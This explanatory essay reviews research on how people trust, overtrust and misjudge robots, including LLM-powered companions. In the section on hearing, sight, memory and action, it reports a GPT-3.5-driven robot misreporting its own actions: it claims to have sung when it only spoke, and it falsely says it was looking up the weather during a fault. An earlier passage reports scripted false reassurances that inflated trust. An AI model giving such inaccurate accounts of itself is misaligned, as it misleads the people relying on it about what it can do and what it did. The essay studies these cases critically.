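In the virtual office, one roundabout trip discouraged most people from relying on the robot. They had noticed the fault. Of the participants it led directly to the meeting room, 98 per cent agreed that it had done a good job of guiding them, compared with only 36 per cent of those it led by the roundabout route.

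Attention may explain much of the difference. Across all versions of the simulation, 126 of the 149 people who did not follow the robot went to the nearby marked exit, whose sign was clearly visible on the screen. In the smoky corridor, few people noticed the exit sign.

Georgia Tech's researchers suggest instead that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Ullrich and colleagues add that people in danger may be glad to hand responsibility to someone else, even a robot. The virtual maze experiments are evidence against the idea that urgency alone makes people follow a robot. Robinette and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with 129 new people, telling them that they would "survive" only if they got out within a minute. Fewer people chose to use the robot at the start (70 per cent, against 85 per cent when a bonus was at stake), and some said they didn't want to put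 their lives in the hands of a machine. After the robot failed once, half stopped using it, whereas in the bonus version 70 per cent used it again, although only 40 per cent said they trusted it. Some used it again out of curiosity, and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none.

In a 2015 experiment, Maha Salem and colleagues likewise found that people obeyed a robot they had little faith in. A home companion robot either worked properly or made errors, then asked participants to do odd things. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on the kind of request, such as whether its effects could be undone.

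Participants in Robinette and colleagues' simulated evacuation abandoned a faulty robot, while Salem's participants obeyed one. Robinette and colleagues thought this was because the evacuees were concentrating on survival, but they also noted that Salem's robot was in a real room. The corridor experiment had both a real robot and an emergency, and people followed the robot. Physical presence therefore explains the three results better than danger does, though this is only a guess because the experiments differ in so many other ways.

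More recent simulations suggest that other people matter as much as the robot's record. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual emergency in which a robot offered to lead participants to an exit on the right, and some of them also saw a crowd running to the left.

| Share who followed the robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
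|---|---|---|
| Robot had made no mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot had made a mistake | 60% | Under 12% |

These figures are for a robot that went with the participant all the way. When each robot only pointed the way to the next one, at most 27 per cent of participants followed, and 2 or 3 per cent did when there was a crowd. Without a crowd, a mistake reduced the share of people following the robot that led the way by only 15 percentage points here, compared with 47 in the 2015 simulation, so the effect of a past mistake varies a lot even within one group's work. Wagner concludes that researchers should back up simulations of emergencies with experiments in real buildings, and says his group's attempts to do this have had mixed results.

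### Overtrust without a human face

The Georgia Tech robot hardly looked human. Its arms were pointers, and they are unlikely to have led anyone to credit it with a mind. Its lettering gave it a role, and its lights and the alarm made the situation look urgent. In the Cornell argument's terms, it had no human abilities for people to generalise from, yet 37 out of 42 people followed it. The expectations gap caused by human-likeness is therefore only one source of overtrust. The evacuation researchers have not measured how much human-likeness would add, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) lists a robot's anthropomorphism among the factors whose effect on evacuees remains speculative.

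A label such as "Emergency Guide Robot" can mislead because a visitor to an office building may assume that the owners have tested the machine. One participant in the maze experiments reported trusting the programmers and not the robot. Trusting the people behind a machine makes sense with lifts and fire extinguishers, but it fails when the owner has put out a prototype.

The same effect occurs with cars. Ullrich and colleagues describe a driver in China who hit a parked car because he thought his Tesla could recognise and react to dangers. He believed from the company's advertising that the car could drive itself, but it had only a driver-assistance system called Autopilot. Other customers there said sales staff had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do.

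People may also go along with a robot they doubt, as in the dormitory experiment that Malle and colleagues cite. Wagner reports that 15 of the people the robot asked to let it in said afterwards they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and that 13 of them let it in anyway. Overestimating the robot's abilities can hardly explain why those 13 did so. They may have thought a bomb very unlikely.

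### Pepper starts to interrupt

The 2026 experiment used a much more sociable robot and involved no emergency. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Science Robotics), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) examined how people respond when a robot they are talking to face to face begins to make mistakes. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each of 50 healthy men spent about two and a half hours in a laboratory with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script.

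Half the men met an expressive Pepper, which made eye contact, gestured as it spoke, and nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while it listened. The other half met a motionless Pepper that used the same script. This isolates expressive behaviour better than comparing two different robots would, because the body, face and voice were the same.

Every man had three interactions with the robot, and each had the same parts:

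1. Pepper and the participant chatted for four minutes about travel, music, food or superpowers.
2. The participant imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three objects. Pepper then argued for one of the others.
3. The participant ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change the ranking.

In the first two interactions, Pepper stayed on topic and gave sound reasons. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices illogically, interrupted, and asked the participant to repeat himself. The researchers chose these errors because they break the rules of conversation. An interruption from a robot can seem rude, whereas a shutdown is only a technical failure.

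The researchers measured trust and rapport with questionnaires after each interaction. They used video recordings to measure how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion, which they called its influence. They also measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, in saliva samples taken at three points. Sensors on the forehead tracked blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which rises with activity there.

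| Measure | What happened when Pepper made mistakes |
|---|---|
| Reported trust | Fell sharply for both versions |
| Influence on decisions | Fell by more than half |
| Oxytocin | Rose |
| Activity in regions used for reasoning about other people | Rose for the expressive version only |

Before the mistakes, the men engaged more with the expressive Pepper. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), by four of the researchers, states that errors then reduced both trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* goes further, reporting that trust fell faster and more dramatically for the expressive version. The first, more cautious account fits better with the researchers' other statements, which report that the expressive version differed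 mainly in how the changes were connected.

For example, suppose that in both groups average trust falls from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale, and the average number of decisions the men change to suit the robot falls from four to two. In the first group, the men who lost the most trust are also the ones who stopped taking advice. In the second, the two changes are unrelated, so some men who lost a lot of trust still take advice while others who lost little ignore it. The averages are the same, but only in the first group can you predict what a man will do from how much trust he has lost.

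The expressive Pepper produced the first pattern, and the motionless Pepper produced something closer to the second. Participants may have judged the motionless robot's suggestions on their merits, and illogical arguments persuade few people, whoever makes them. They may have judged the expressive robot itself as well as its suggestions. Topoglu and colleagues similarly interpret the brain activity as a sign that people took the expressive robot's errors as breaches of manners and the motionless robot's errors as glitches.

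### How much the Pepper experiment can show

When the expressive robot erred, two regions at the front of the brain worked together more closely. This closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, meaning that they looked for the pattern in the data instead of predicting it and then testing it. The results are also correlations, so they don't show that oxytocin caused the loss of trust. Someone who was already annoyed with the robot might well have both higher oxytocin and lower trust.

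Two groups of 25 are small for a claim about links between measures. If each man contributed one data point, a correlation of 0.5 in one group would not differ significantly from a correlation of zero in the other. The chain appeared only with the expressive robot, which is weaker evidence than a direct test showing that the two robots differed.

Order is another problem, because in the main sequence the mistakes always came last, after two long interactions with the same robot. Some of the fall in influence could have come from participants getting tired or bored, or learning to hold their ground. Comparing the two versions of Pepper only partly solves this, because the expressive robot may have been more tiring, or its novelty may have worn off faster. Topoglu and colleagues also ran analyses in which the order varied, and they describe the support from these as small but in the same direction.

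All the participants were young men, they met only one kind of robot, and the sensors reached only the front of the brain. Ayaz and colleagues want to repeat the work with women, mixed groups, other cultures and other robots. (Hasan Ayaz, the senior researcher, owns a small share in a company that makes such sensors, which the Drexel account discloses.)

A robot that starts to defend its choices illogically ought to lose influence, and the fall of more than half in Pepper's influence is roughly what calibrated trust requires. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers, told George Mason University that trust should be "calibrated rather than simply maximized". The researchers could measure whether Pepper changed the men's minds but not whether their decisions got worse, because tasks such as ranking five paintings by personal preference have no wrong answers.

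### A robot that admits its mistakes

Most robots that work with people will fail more than once, sometimes in the same way each time. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied repeated failures with 54 people at the University of Melbourne, none of whom had worked with robots. Each person solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed TIAGo robot, fitting seven flat pieces together to make a shape such as a cat. The robot placed four of the pieces and the participant placed three.

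The robot failed on purpose in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It could freeze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or close its gripper on nothing and carry on as if it had a piece. Eighteen people saw the same failure all three times, and 36 saw three different failures. The researchers also varied how the robot reacted. It either said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to fix any problem, or named its mistake, apologised and, where necessary, corrected it.

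After the first puzzle, in which the robot made no mistakes, people rated it 6.66 out of 7 for qualities such as reliability and competence. The rating fell to 5.69 after the first failure and was still around that level at the end. The robot handled most of its 24 pieces without trouble, so a rating well above the middle of the scale may have been about right. The first rating is harder to justify, because it was based on only four correctly placed pieces.

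Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that different failures damage people's opinion of a robot more than the same failure repeated, because they make the whole machine look faulty. Their evidence is weak. Varying the failures had no significant effect on trust. People who had seen two different failures rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same one twice, but the difference was barely significant and had disappeared by the third failure.

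The effect of admitting a mistake was much clearer. When the robot had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged this than if it said nothing. A vague admission worked about as well as a precise one with a correction. One participant said of the silent robot, "I didn't know what I should do next." Some liked being asked to help, while others thought the robot should have dealt with the problem itself. When the robot had frozen, acknowledging it made no reliable difference to trust, and several participants thought the pause was processing time.

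These results are more encouraging than those of Yadollahi and colleagues, who found in a video study that an explanation did little for a Pepper that had dropped something. The Melbourne participants had to finish the puzzle, so an acknowledgement was useful as well as polite, because they could tell from it whether the next move was theirs.

However, repairing trust can make it less accurate. In their 2015 virtual office experiment, Robinette and colleagues had the robot apologise for its roundabout route or promise to be a better guide. Neither helped straight after the mistake. When the robot apologised or promised during the emergency instead, about the same share of people followed it as followed a robot that had made no mistake. Saying "This exit is closer" also worked, although the robot's exit was no closer than the other one and participants did not try to check. These statements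 made people more willing to follow the robot without improving its navigation, so a designer who used them could produce overtrust.

An explanation can also correct a misjudgement. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to come when called. The player could not see that it was helping someone else escape. Half the players got the message "I'm busy", while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

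| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial loss of trust, but players who got it had regained almost all of that trust by the end. Here the robot had behaved well throughout, so the players who heard only "I'm busy" ended up with the wrong opinion of it.

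An apology may also restore a different kind of trust from the kind the failure damaged. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people did construction-like tasks with a four-legged robot that showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance after it failed. People regained 44 per cent of their lost trust when the robot delivered materials and 38 per cent when it gathered information. Most of the recovery was in their opinion of how the robot communicated. Their belief in its competence recovered only partly, which is reasonable after an apology. Promises are riskier than apologies. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing, as expectancy disconfirmation would predict.

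### Whether the gap spoils joint work

The Cornell warning was that human-like abilities raise expectations, the robot falls short, and people and robots then work together less well. The evacuation and the Pepper experiment each support part of this. In the evacuation, people relied on a faulty guide, and some headed for a blocked room, which could have killed them in a real fire. But their expectations did not come from the robot being human-like. With Pepper, human-like behaviour changed how people reacted to mistakes, but on average they became less trusting and less easily influenced with either version. De Visser says that expressiveness "raises a bar the robot then fails to clear". That may be right, but the researchers asked the men about trust and rapport, not about what they expected Pepper to be able to do, so nobody knows how much they expected of it.

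The two experiments also point to opposite harms, since people may keep relying on a robot that has already failed or stop listening to one that is still useful. The difference may partly depend on where the fault appeared. In the corridor, the robot's earlier mistake concerned the way to a meeting room, and its advice in the emergency looked plausible. Participants questioned the robot only when its advice was obviously wrong. Pepper's fault was in the advice itself, because its arguments were illogical. People may be far quicker to discount advice they can see is bad than an adviser with a bad record, which would make fluent, plausible mistakes the most dangerous. The virtual office doesn't fit this account, since people there did abandon a guide because of its record.

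Neither experiment measured how the robot's human-likeness affected the joint work. A meta-analysis by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch (2021) comes closer to doing so. They pooled the results of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that human-like design had, on average, a medium-sized positive effect on how people perceived, felt about and behaved towards robots. The benefit was most consistent for robots with a social purpose. They found no positive effect on how well people performed tasks with a robot, or on how safe they thought it was.

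The pooled studies are a fair objection to stripping robots of every human feature because of the expectations gap. People do tend to like human-like robots better, and the men in the 2026 experiment engaged more with the expressive Pepper until it went wrong. But the pooled studies show no clear effect on performance either way, which weakens both the hope that human-likeness improves the work and the Cornell warning of large and general harm. Benefits and harms could be cancelling each other out, or most of the tasks may have been too easy for misjudging the robot to matter.

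Reliability has a better-documented connection with trust. Robinette and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, based on 11 papers, in which the robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust, with a correlation of 0.34. Later reviews have focused on how to repair broken trust and have found no dependable method. Webb and colleagues report that a recent review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations found mixed results. Another team tested all four against repeated failures, and none fully restored trust.

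## Robots that talk through a language model: from scripted speech to open conversation

In the 2026 Pepper experiment, a hidden operator worked from a script, and engineers or experimenters also wrote most of what earlier robots said. A robot that speaks through a large language model composes its own replies, so people can talk to it about anything. If such a robot greets a visitor fluently and she concludes that it will understand her answer, she is often right. But its fluency is still weak evidence of whether it can see her, will remember her tomorrow or could fetch her coat.

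### How the robot produces a reply

A language model of the kind in these experiments takes a passage of text and predicts how it continues, a word or part of a word at a time. Engineers have to connect it to other software before a robot can hold a conversation with it. Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025), in *Between reality and delusion*, describe one such robot in detail. At KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm they built a companion for older people from a Furhat robot head and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It produced each reply in five steps:

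1. A microphone recorded the person until it had picked up a set length of silence.
2. Google's speech recognition software turned the recording into text.
3. The robot's program added this text to a prompt, which described the robot's character and contained the whole conversation so far, and sent it to GPT-3.5.
4. GPT-3.5 returned a reply as text.
5. Amazon's speech software turned the reply into sound, and the robot's lips moved to match.

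A separate program controlled the robot's face. It tracked the person's head so that the robot could look at her, and it made the robot blink, glance away, smile and raise its eyebrows. The smiles and raised eyebrows came at random, even while the person was talking, because the robot did not process her words until she had stopped. It might therefore smile while someone described a funeral. Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that the expressions could be out of place.

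The first step causes most of the interruptions. The program only measures silence, so it cannot tell a pause for thought from the end of a turn. Furhat's standard setting is 0.8 seconds. Irfan and colleagues raised it to 1.2 seconds because older people pause more, then to 1.8 after a first trial. GPT-3.5 then took about 2.4 seconds to reply, so people waited about 4.2 seconds in all. Going back to 0.8 seconds would have shortened the wait by one second, but the robot would have talked over anyone who stopped for a second to find a word.

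The robot also recorded nothing while it was speaking or waiting for the language model's reply. People often filled a long silence by saying more, and the robot then answered only the first part of what they had said.

| Average per conversation | First trial, 2022 (6 people, in English) | Second trial, 2023 (28 people, in Swedish) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in minutes | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Times the robot interrupted | 14.0 | 3.2 |
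| Times it repeated a reply word for word | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| Times it misheard badly enough to disrupt the talk | 3.7 | 0.2 |

In the first trial, the robot asked one man the same question about swimming in the sea 12 times in a row. Before the second trial, the researchers added a red light that came on when the robot stopped listening, and they made the robot look away while it waited for a reply. They attribute the drop in interruptions to these signals, but they had also lengthened the silence setting, switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 and let people speak their own language. Some people in the first group had paused to search for an English word, so the change of language may have reduced interruptions as much as the light did.

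These delays date from 2022 and 2023, and faster models shorten the wait for a reply. It is harder to remove the time a robot spends waiting for silence to judge whether the person has finished speaking. Irfan and colleagues suggest software that predicts the end of a turn from the speaker's words, intonation and gaze, or that prepares likely replies while the person is still talking. A robot can also fill the gap with "Hmm" or "Let me think", though people may soon find that repetitive.

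### The habitability gap

Years before these trials, Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, explained why better speech technology can be harder to use. Every caller knows what to say to a telephone system that accepts only "yes" and "no". A system that accepts a few dozen commands is more useful. If it accepts many kinds of sentence but not all, callers no longer know what they can say, and they fail more often than with the yes-or-no system. Moore (2016), in *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?*, calls this drop in usability the habitability gap. He took the usability curve from a 2006 talk by Mike Phillips and compares its shape to the uncanny valley, where people's unease fades again once the likeness to a human is nearly perfect. By the same logic, a speech system should become easy to use again once it can handle almost anything a person might say.

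Moore had Siri and similar phone assistants in mind. In a survey he cites, 13 per cent of respondents used one every day, while 46 per cent had tried one once and given up, mainly because it was inaccurate or they felt it lacked privacy.

Moore gave two explanations, one of which has held up much better than the other. One is that the parts of a speech system are not equally good, and people judge the whole by the most impressive part. A natural human voice encourages people to talk naturally to software that can't follow them. Moore therefore advised designers to match the whole system to its weakest component, which means giving a robot a robot's voice. He quotes the designer Bruce Balentine: "It's better to be a good machine than a bad person". Users may get used to a mismatch, but Moore argued that this takes long exposure and that a bad first encounter makes further use less likely.

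The other explanation was more pessimistic. People talk by constantly working out what the other person has in mind, which they can do because they have similar bodies and experiences of the world. Moore suspected that there was no such thing as half a language, and that a machine without this common ground might never sustain a productive conversation outside narrow subjects. He compared the attempt to building a faster-than-light vehicle. But he acknowledged that unequal partners sometimes communicate well, as adults do with small children and people do with dogs.

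*Talking with Robots* (Moore, 2019) still described a large gap between the formulaic speech of machines and the flexibility of human conversation. Moore hoped that studying robots whose talk is tied to a shared physical setting would help to close it. Language models closed much of it through training on enormous amounts of text instead. In the second Stockholm trial, people, most of whom had never met a robot, talked to one for seven minutes about their families, politics and UFOs. The faster-than-light comparison was wrong as a forecast of how well machines would use words.

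The advice about the weakest component still applies, but language is no longer that component. A robot's hearing, timing, sight and movement now lag behind its language, and better speech increases the mismatch.

Huang and Moore also used their Sheffield conversations to test whether a matching face and voice would help. Their Furhat robot had an adult's face and voice, a child's face and voice, or a robot-like face with a voice like a Dalek's from *Doctor Who*. Over 156 conversations, face and voice significantly affected how warm people expected the robot to be, but had no significant effect on how they judged it afterwards. The robot's role in the conversation made more difference. If this holds for robots with language models, a robotic voice may lower expectations at first, but the conversation will soon matter more.

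### Pepper with a language model

Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, examined what a body adds to a language model. Each of 32 people in Wisconsin used GPT-3.5 in three ways: by typing, by talking to the robot Pepper's voice from behind a black screen, and by talking to Pepper in full view. The researchers divided the participants among four tasks: making up a story, packing for a trip, learning to prepare a café drink and haggling over a second-hand item.

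Failures such as interruptions and misheard words were least common when people typed and most common with the hidden voice. Seeing the robot helped, because it lowered its arms or tilted its head when it had finished speaking. People were more satisfied with typing than with the voice, and slightly more satisfied with typing than with the robot. Their ratings of intelligence, likeability and human-likeness did not differ significantly between the three, so there was no sign in the questionnaires that a body made the same language model seem cleverer.

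Judging by the interviews, the language model made people expect more of the robot's body. Five of those who learned to make a drink pictured the robot using its arms to show them how, and people expected its gestures to be as sophisticated as its speech. One found its random movements slightly creepy "when the way it talked was such high quality". In the storytelling task, four people felt uncomfortable making things up in front of a robot they thought was smart, and one of them thought "they might remember this".

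Kim and colleagues conclude that these expectations came from the robot's command of language as well as its physical form, since nobody looked for gestures from the text window or the hidden voice. That comparison can't establish this, because people have no reason to look for gestures from something without a visible body. The right comparison would be a Pepper with simple scripted speech, which the researchers acknowledge they lacked, explaining that they found it hard to decide what it should be like. The remarks of the participant who contrasted the robot's movements with its speech are better evidence for their view, but they come from only one person.

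Visitors to a festival reacted to some of the same things. For *First impressions of a humanoid social robot with natural language capabilities*, Herath, Busby Grant and colleagues (2025) collected comments from 88 people who had talked to a Pepper connected to ChatGPT at an innovation festival, which the Collaborative Robotics Lab names as the ACT UnCharted Festival. The visitors had mixed feelings. They commented on the robot's body and movements, had expectations about personal connection and the rituals of meeting someone, and raised questions of diversity and inclusion. Herath and colleagues analysed the comments by theme, which shows what occurred to people but not how common each expectation was. Visitors to an innovation festival are also probably more interested in robots than most people.

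In an experiment by Rosén and colleagues (2024), 31 people talked twice to a Pepper robot that used GPT-3, an earlier language model. They arrived with different expectations of the robot, and their expectations did not converge over the two conversations.

This matters because all 31 people talked to the same robot. If talking to it had taught them what it could do, the optimists' expectations should have fallen and the sceptics' risen. Individual opinions can change without this happening. To use invented figures, if one person at first expects the robot to understand 80 sentences out of 100 and later expects 90, while another goes from 20 to 30, both have changed their minds but are still 60 apart.

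Open conversation may be part of the reason people judge the same robot differently. Everyone who meets a scripted robot hears roughly the same lines, but each person who talks to a robot that uses a language model has a different conversation. Someone who asks for a recipe may get an excellent answer, while someone who mentions an unusual name may spend two minutes correcting what the robot heard, so each has real evidence about a different ability.

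### Judging a language model by one answer

Once a robot can answer questions on any subject, people have to guess which subjects it is good at. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this guess in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Their survey used text and no robot, but a person who tries two questions on a talking Pepper and then decides what else to ask it is making the same kind of guess.

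They begin with an example in which a more capable model serves its user worse. Model A answers only arithmetic questions, and answers them correctly. Model B also answers questions on multivariable calculus but fails on single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries model A sees that it can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets only right answers. A user who sees model B handle multivariable calculus assumes that it can do all mathematics. If this user asks equally often about all three topics, a third of the answers will be wrong.

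To study how people generalise, the researchers asked them how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, both before and after showing them how it had answered another question. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 standard tests of language models that covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's minds. When it did, the pattern was regular enough for a small language model called BERT to learn. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT could tell which was which about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On average, it predicted a 0.46 probability that a wrong answer would change people's minds, and 0.32 for a right answer. As might happen when a teacher judges a pupil, missing an easy question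 about colours, for example, lowered the estimate for a hard chemistry question, while getting the easy one right hardly raised it.

Language models' mistakes sometimes differed from those a pupil would make. Llama-2, for example, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then got an almost identical puzzle wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's confidence would match their performance. For each question:

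**credit = confidence, if the model is right; α × doubt, if the model is wrong**

Confidence and doubt add up to 1. The number α is how many times worse it is to rely on a wrong answer than to miss a right one. If α is 1, it makes sense to use the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If α is 99, as it might be for medical advice, the user should be at least 99 per cent sure that the answer is right. The researchers divided the credit by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1.

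| Model | Use it if 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (small) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (large version) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, because people see a few good answers and overestimate what the model can do.

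The high-stakes result is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 led Alpaca by 0.103 in the first column and trailed it by 0.013 in the last, and the researchers calculated the scores from only 500 pairs of questions. With α at 99, the score mostly reflects how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. It doesn't account for how many questions the model gets wrong, and GPT-4 got fewer wrong. The confidence figures were also BERT's predictions, not measurements from people choosing whether to use these models.

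The study's ranking of models is now mainly of historical interest. By late 2026 the strongest language models equal or exceed most people on many knowledge tasks, so high confidence in their answers is justified far more often than it was in 2024. The finding that people generalise in a regular way and give more weight to a mistake than to a success may last, though Vafa and colleagues expected the pattern to change as people came to understand language models better, and recommended repeating the survey over time.

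### Hearing, sight, memory and action

Language models can usually make sense of what people say to them, so the expectations gap has moved to abilities unrelated to language. The second Stockholm trial shows several examples.

The robot's speech recognition software made about 35 errors for every 100 words, counting wrong, missing and added words. Some of the missing words were spoken while the robot was not listening. Yet 61 per cent of participants agreed that the robot understood them. GPT-3.5 could usually produce a sensible reply to a half-heard sentence, so the errors seldom showed. The robot also interrupted 24 of the 28 participants, but 71 per cent agreed that it had not interrupted them, so at least 16 people must have overlooked an interruption or not counted it as one. Like the invented museum robot with its vague replies, this robot gave people little chance to correct their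 mental model of it.

People can easily overestimate what a robot sees because its eyes follow them around. One of Kim's participants wanted to "impress the robot, because he is watching me". The Stockholm robot tracked faces to create what the researchers called "the illusion of agency and awareness", but GPT-3.5 received nothing from its camera. During a snowstorm, the robot told someone that the weather was sunny. Many newer language models can interpret pictures, so a robot's makers can now connect its camera to the model, but a visitor cannot tell from how well the robot talks whether they have done so.

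People can overestimate or underestimate a robot's memory. GPT-3.5 kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, the program resent the full text at every turn. For later meetings, the researchers had to store a summary and add it to the prompt. Without such a summary, a robot will treat a friend of six months as a stranger, even after a warm conversation the day before. In the second group, 71 per cent wanted the robot to remember their conversations, although 54 per cent were worried about privacy.

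The first Stockholm robot stored more from its conversations than people thought. It kept facts that had come up about its own character, so it asked some participants about topics that earlier ones had discussed. One man said of the robot that he was "pretty sure he wouldn't gossip". He was thinking of it as a discreet acquaintance, but what it repeated depended on which files its program reused.

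A robot's claims can exceed its abilities most when they concern physical actions. Participants in the second trial asked the robot, which is only a head, to book a restaurant or sing, and some invited it to visit. When one person asked for a song, the robot read out the lyrics of an English song in a Swedish accent. The participant objected that it had only talked, and the robot replied that it had sung the song. GPT-3.5 had written a text in which a robot sings, but it had no information about how the robot sounded.

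A robot that talks through a language model can overstate its abilities without anyone having scripted the claim, which gives the expectations gap a source that barely existed before. The robot made false or outdated statements, including exaggerations of what it could do, in 11 of the 28 conversations. Some concerned its own behaviour. When a software fault left it silent and a participant remarked on this, it answered, "I was just trying to find information about the weather." Irfan and colleagues regard this as a good way of rescuing the conversation, and it was, but it also falsely told the participant that the robot had been looking something up.

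The researchers' design choices made such statements more likely. Their prompt described the robot as a friendly companion called Linda who talked about her own experiences. They also avoided the models behind ChatGPT, which often began replies with a reminder that an AI has no preferences or feelings, because such reminders would make the conversation less natural. They did not intend to deceive anyone, and the prompt stated that Linda was a robot. Nine of the 28 participants asked it questions that suit a person, such as whether it had watched TV, but 79 per cent disagreed that it felt like a real person. Many people evidently play along with a character without believing in it. The more practical risk is that they believe what the character tells them about the machine or the world. One participant began to doubt their own correct memory of when a television series was made.

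More recent studies of such robots do not always test whether people judge them accurately. Satake et al. (2026), in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, used group sessions with a robot and home trials to explore the expectations and concerns of older people in Britain and Japan. They concentrated on whether people found the robot acceptable, which someone can do while being wrong about what it remembers.

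### Knowing more than people expect

People may now underestimate a robot's general knowledge. The Stockholm robot got bus times and restaurants wrong partly because its model's training data ended in June 2021 and it could not look anything up. A robot with a current model and an internet connection can answer far more questions correctly than almost anyone. People whose idea of a talking machine comes from the phone assistants of the 2010s may never ask such a robot anything difficult. One of Kim's participants was surprised that Pepper, using a model now several generations old, could answer every spontaneous question about making a drink.

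Speech recognition errors can also hide this knowledge. In the first Stockholm trial, a woman said she read a lot and liked picking berries. The software transcribed this as something about "locks", and the robot asked her to tell it more about them. When she tried to explain berries, the software made another error and the robot asked what a lock was. She finally asked whether it wanted her to explain how to pick them. GPT-3.5 could have told her which berries grow in Swedish forests and how to cook them. But if people give more weight to a mistake than to a success, as Vafa and colleagues found, she would have had little reason to ask.

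## Robots bought for the home: talking companions and the new humanoids

Most people in the experiments so far met a robot once, for a few minutes. Someone who has a robot at home has months to correct a wrong idea of it, and can permanently stop using it.

### A rabbit in the living room

Between October 2012 and May 2013, researchers in the Netherlands placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months. They surveyed the households with questionnaires and interviewed 21 of them repeatedly (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology in domestic environments*, 2018).

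The robot, Karotz, was rabbit-shaped, 30 centimetres high and permanently connected to the internet. It took spoken commands, moved its ears and had a light in its belly. The researchers set up each one to give the news and local weather, play radio stations, speak reminders and say random phrases, which they hoped would make it seem more alive. Households could add other applications and use the robot as much or as little as they liked. It understood English and German but not Dutch.

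The researchers timed the six rounds of interviews to match the stages they expected people to pass through, and sorted the 1,663 remarks by topic.

| Time of interview | People interviewed | Remarks about exploring the robot | Remarks about being used to it | Remarks showing emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before it arrived | 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The day it arrived | 21 | 13% | 1% | 0% |
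| Two weeks after | 18 | 21% | 2% | 1% |
| One month after | 17 | 15% | 13% | 2% |
| Two months after | 13 | 7% | 21% | 2% |
| Six months after | 7 | 1% | 22% | 8% |

Before the rabbit arrived, people compared it to a media player, an alarm clock or a smartphone, and one student doubted it would make any difference to her home. On the day it came, they talked most about its benefits, such as hearing the weather forecast without turning on a computer. Two weeks later, they were finding that some applications failed because the robot did not work well. After a month, most said the novelty had begun to fade, and after two months it had gone.

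During the study, people's opinion of the robot fell at first and rose again later. This could happen if novelty wears off faster than familiarity builds. The effect of novelty shrinks as people find out what the robot does, while familiarity can make them like it more, because people tend to like something more after meeting it repeatedly. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect. To use invented numbers, novelty might add three points to a household's rating on the first day, one point after a month and nothing after two months, while familiarity adds nothing on the first day, half a point after a month, one point after two months and two points by the sixth month. The total would go from 3 to 1.5 to 1 and back up to 2. A study would find only a decline if it stopped after a month, and only a rise if it began after two months.

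Most households had not settled into regular use after two months, even though the novelty had worn off. De Graaf and colleagues regard losing novelty and forming a habit as separate processes. They cite research in which a new behaviour took 66 days on average to become a habit, ranging from 18 days for drinking a daily glass of water to 254 for doing 50 push-ups after morning coffee.

### The households that gave up

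Fourteen of the 21 interviewees had left by the sixth month, eight of them within the first two months. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017) collects the reasons people gave across the whole study for refusing or abandoning the robot. *Machine Learning and Social Robotics for Detecting Early Signs of Dementia* (Jonell, Mendelson and colleagues, 2017) summarises them as too little enjoyment and too little use, regardless of age, in a group aged 8 to 77. De Graaf and colleagues advise designers to make a robot enjoyable and easy to use if they want people to start using it, and useful if they want people to keep using it.

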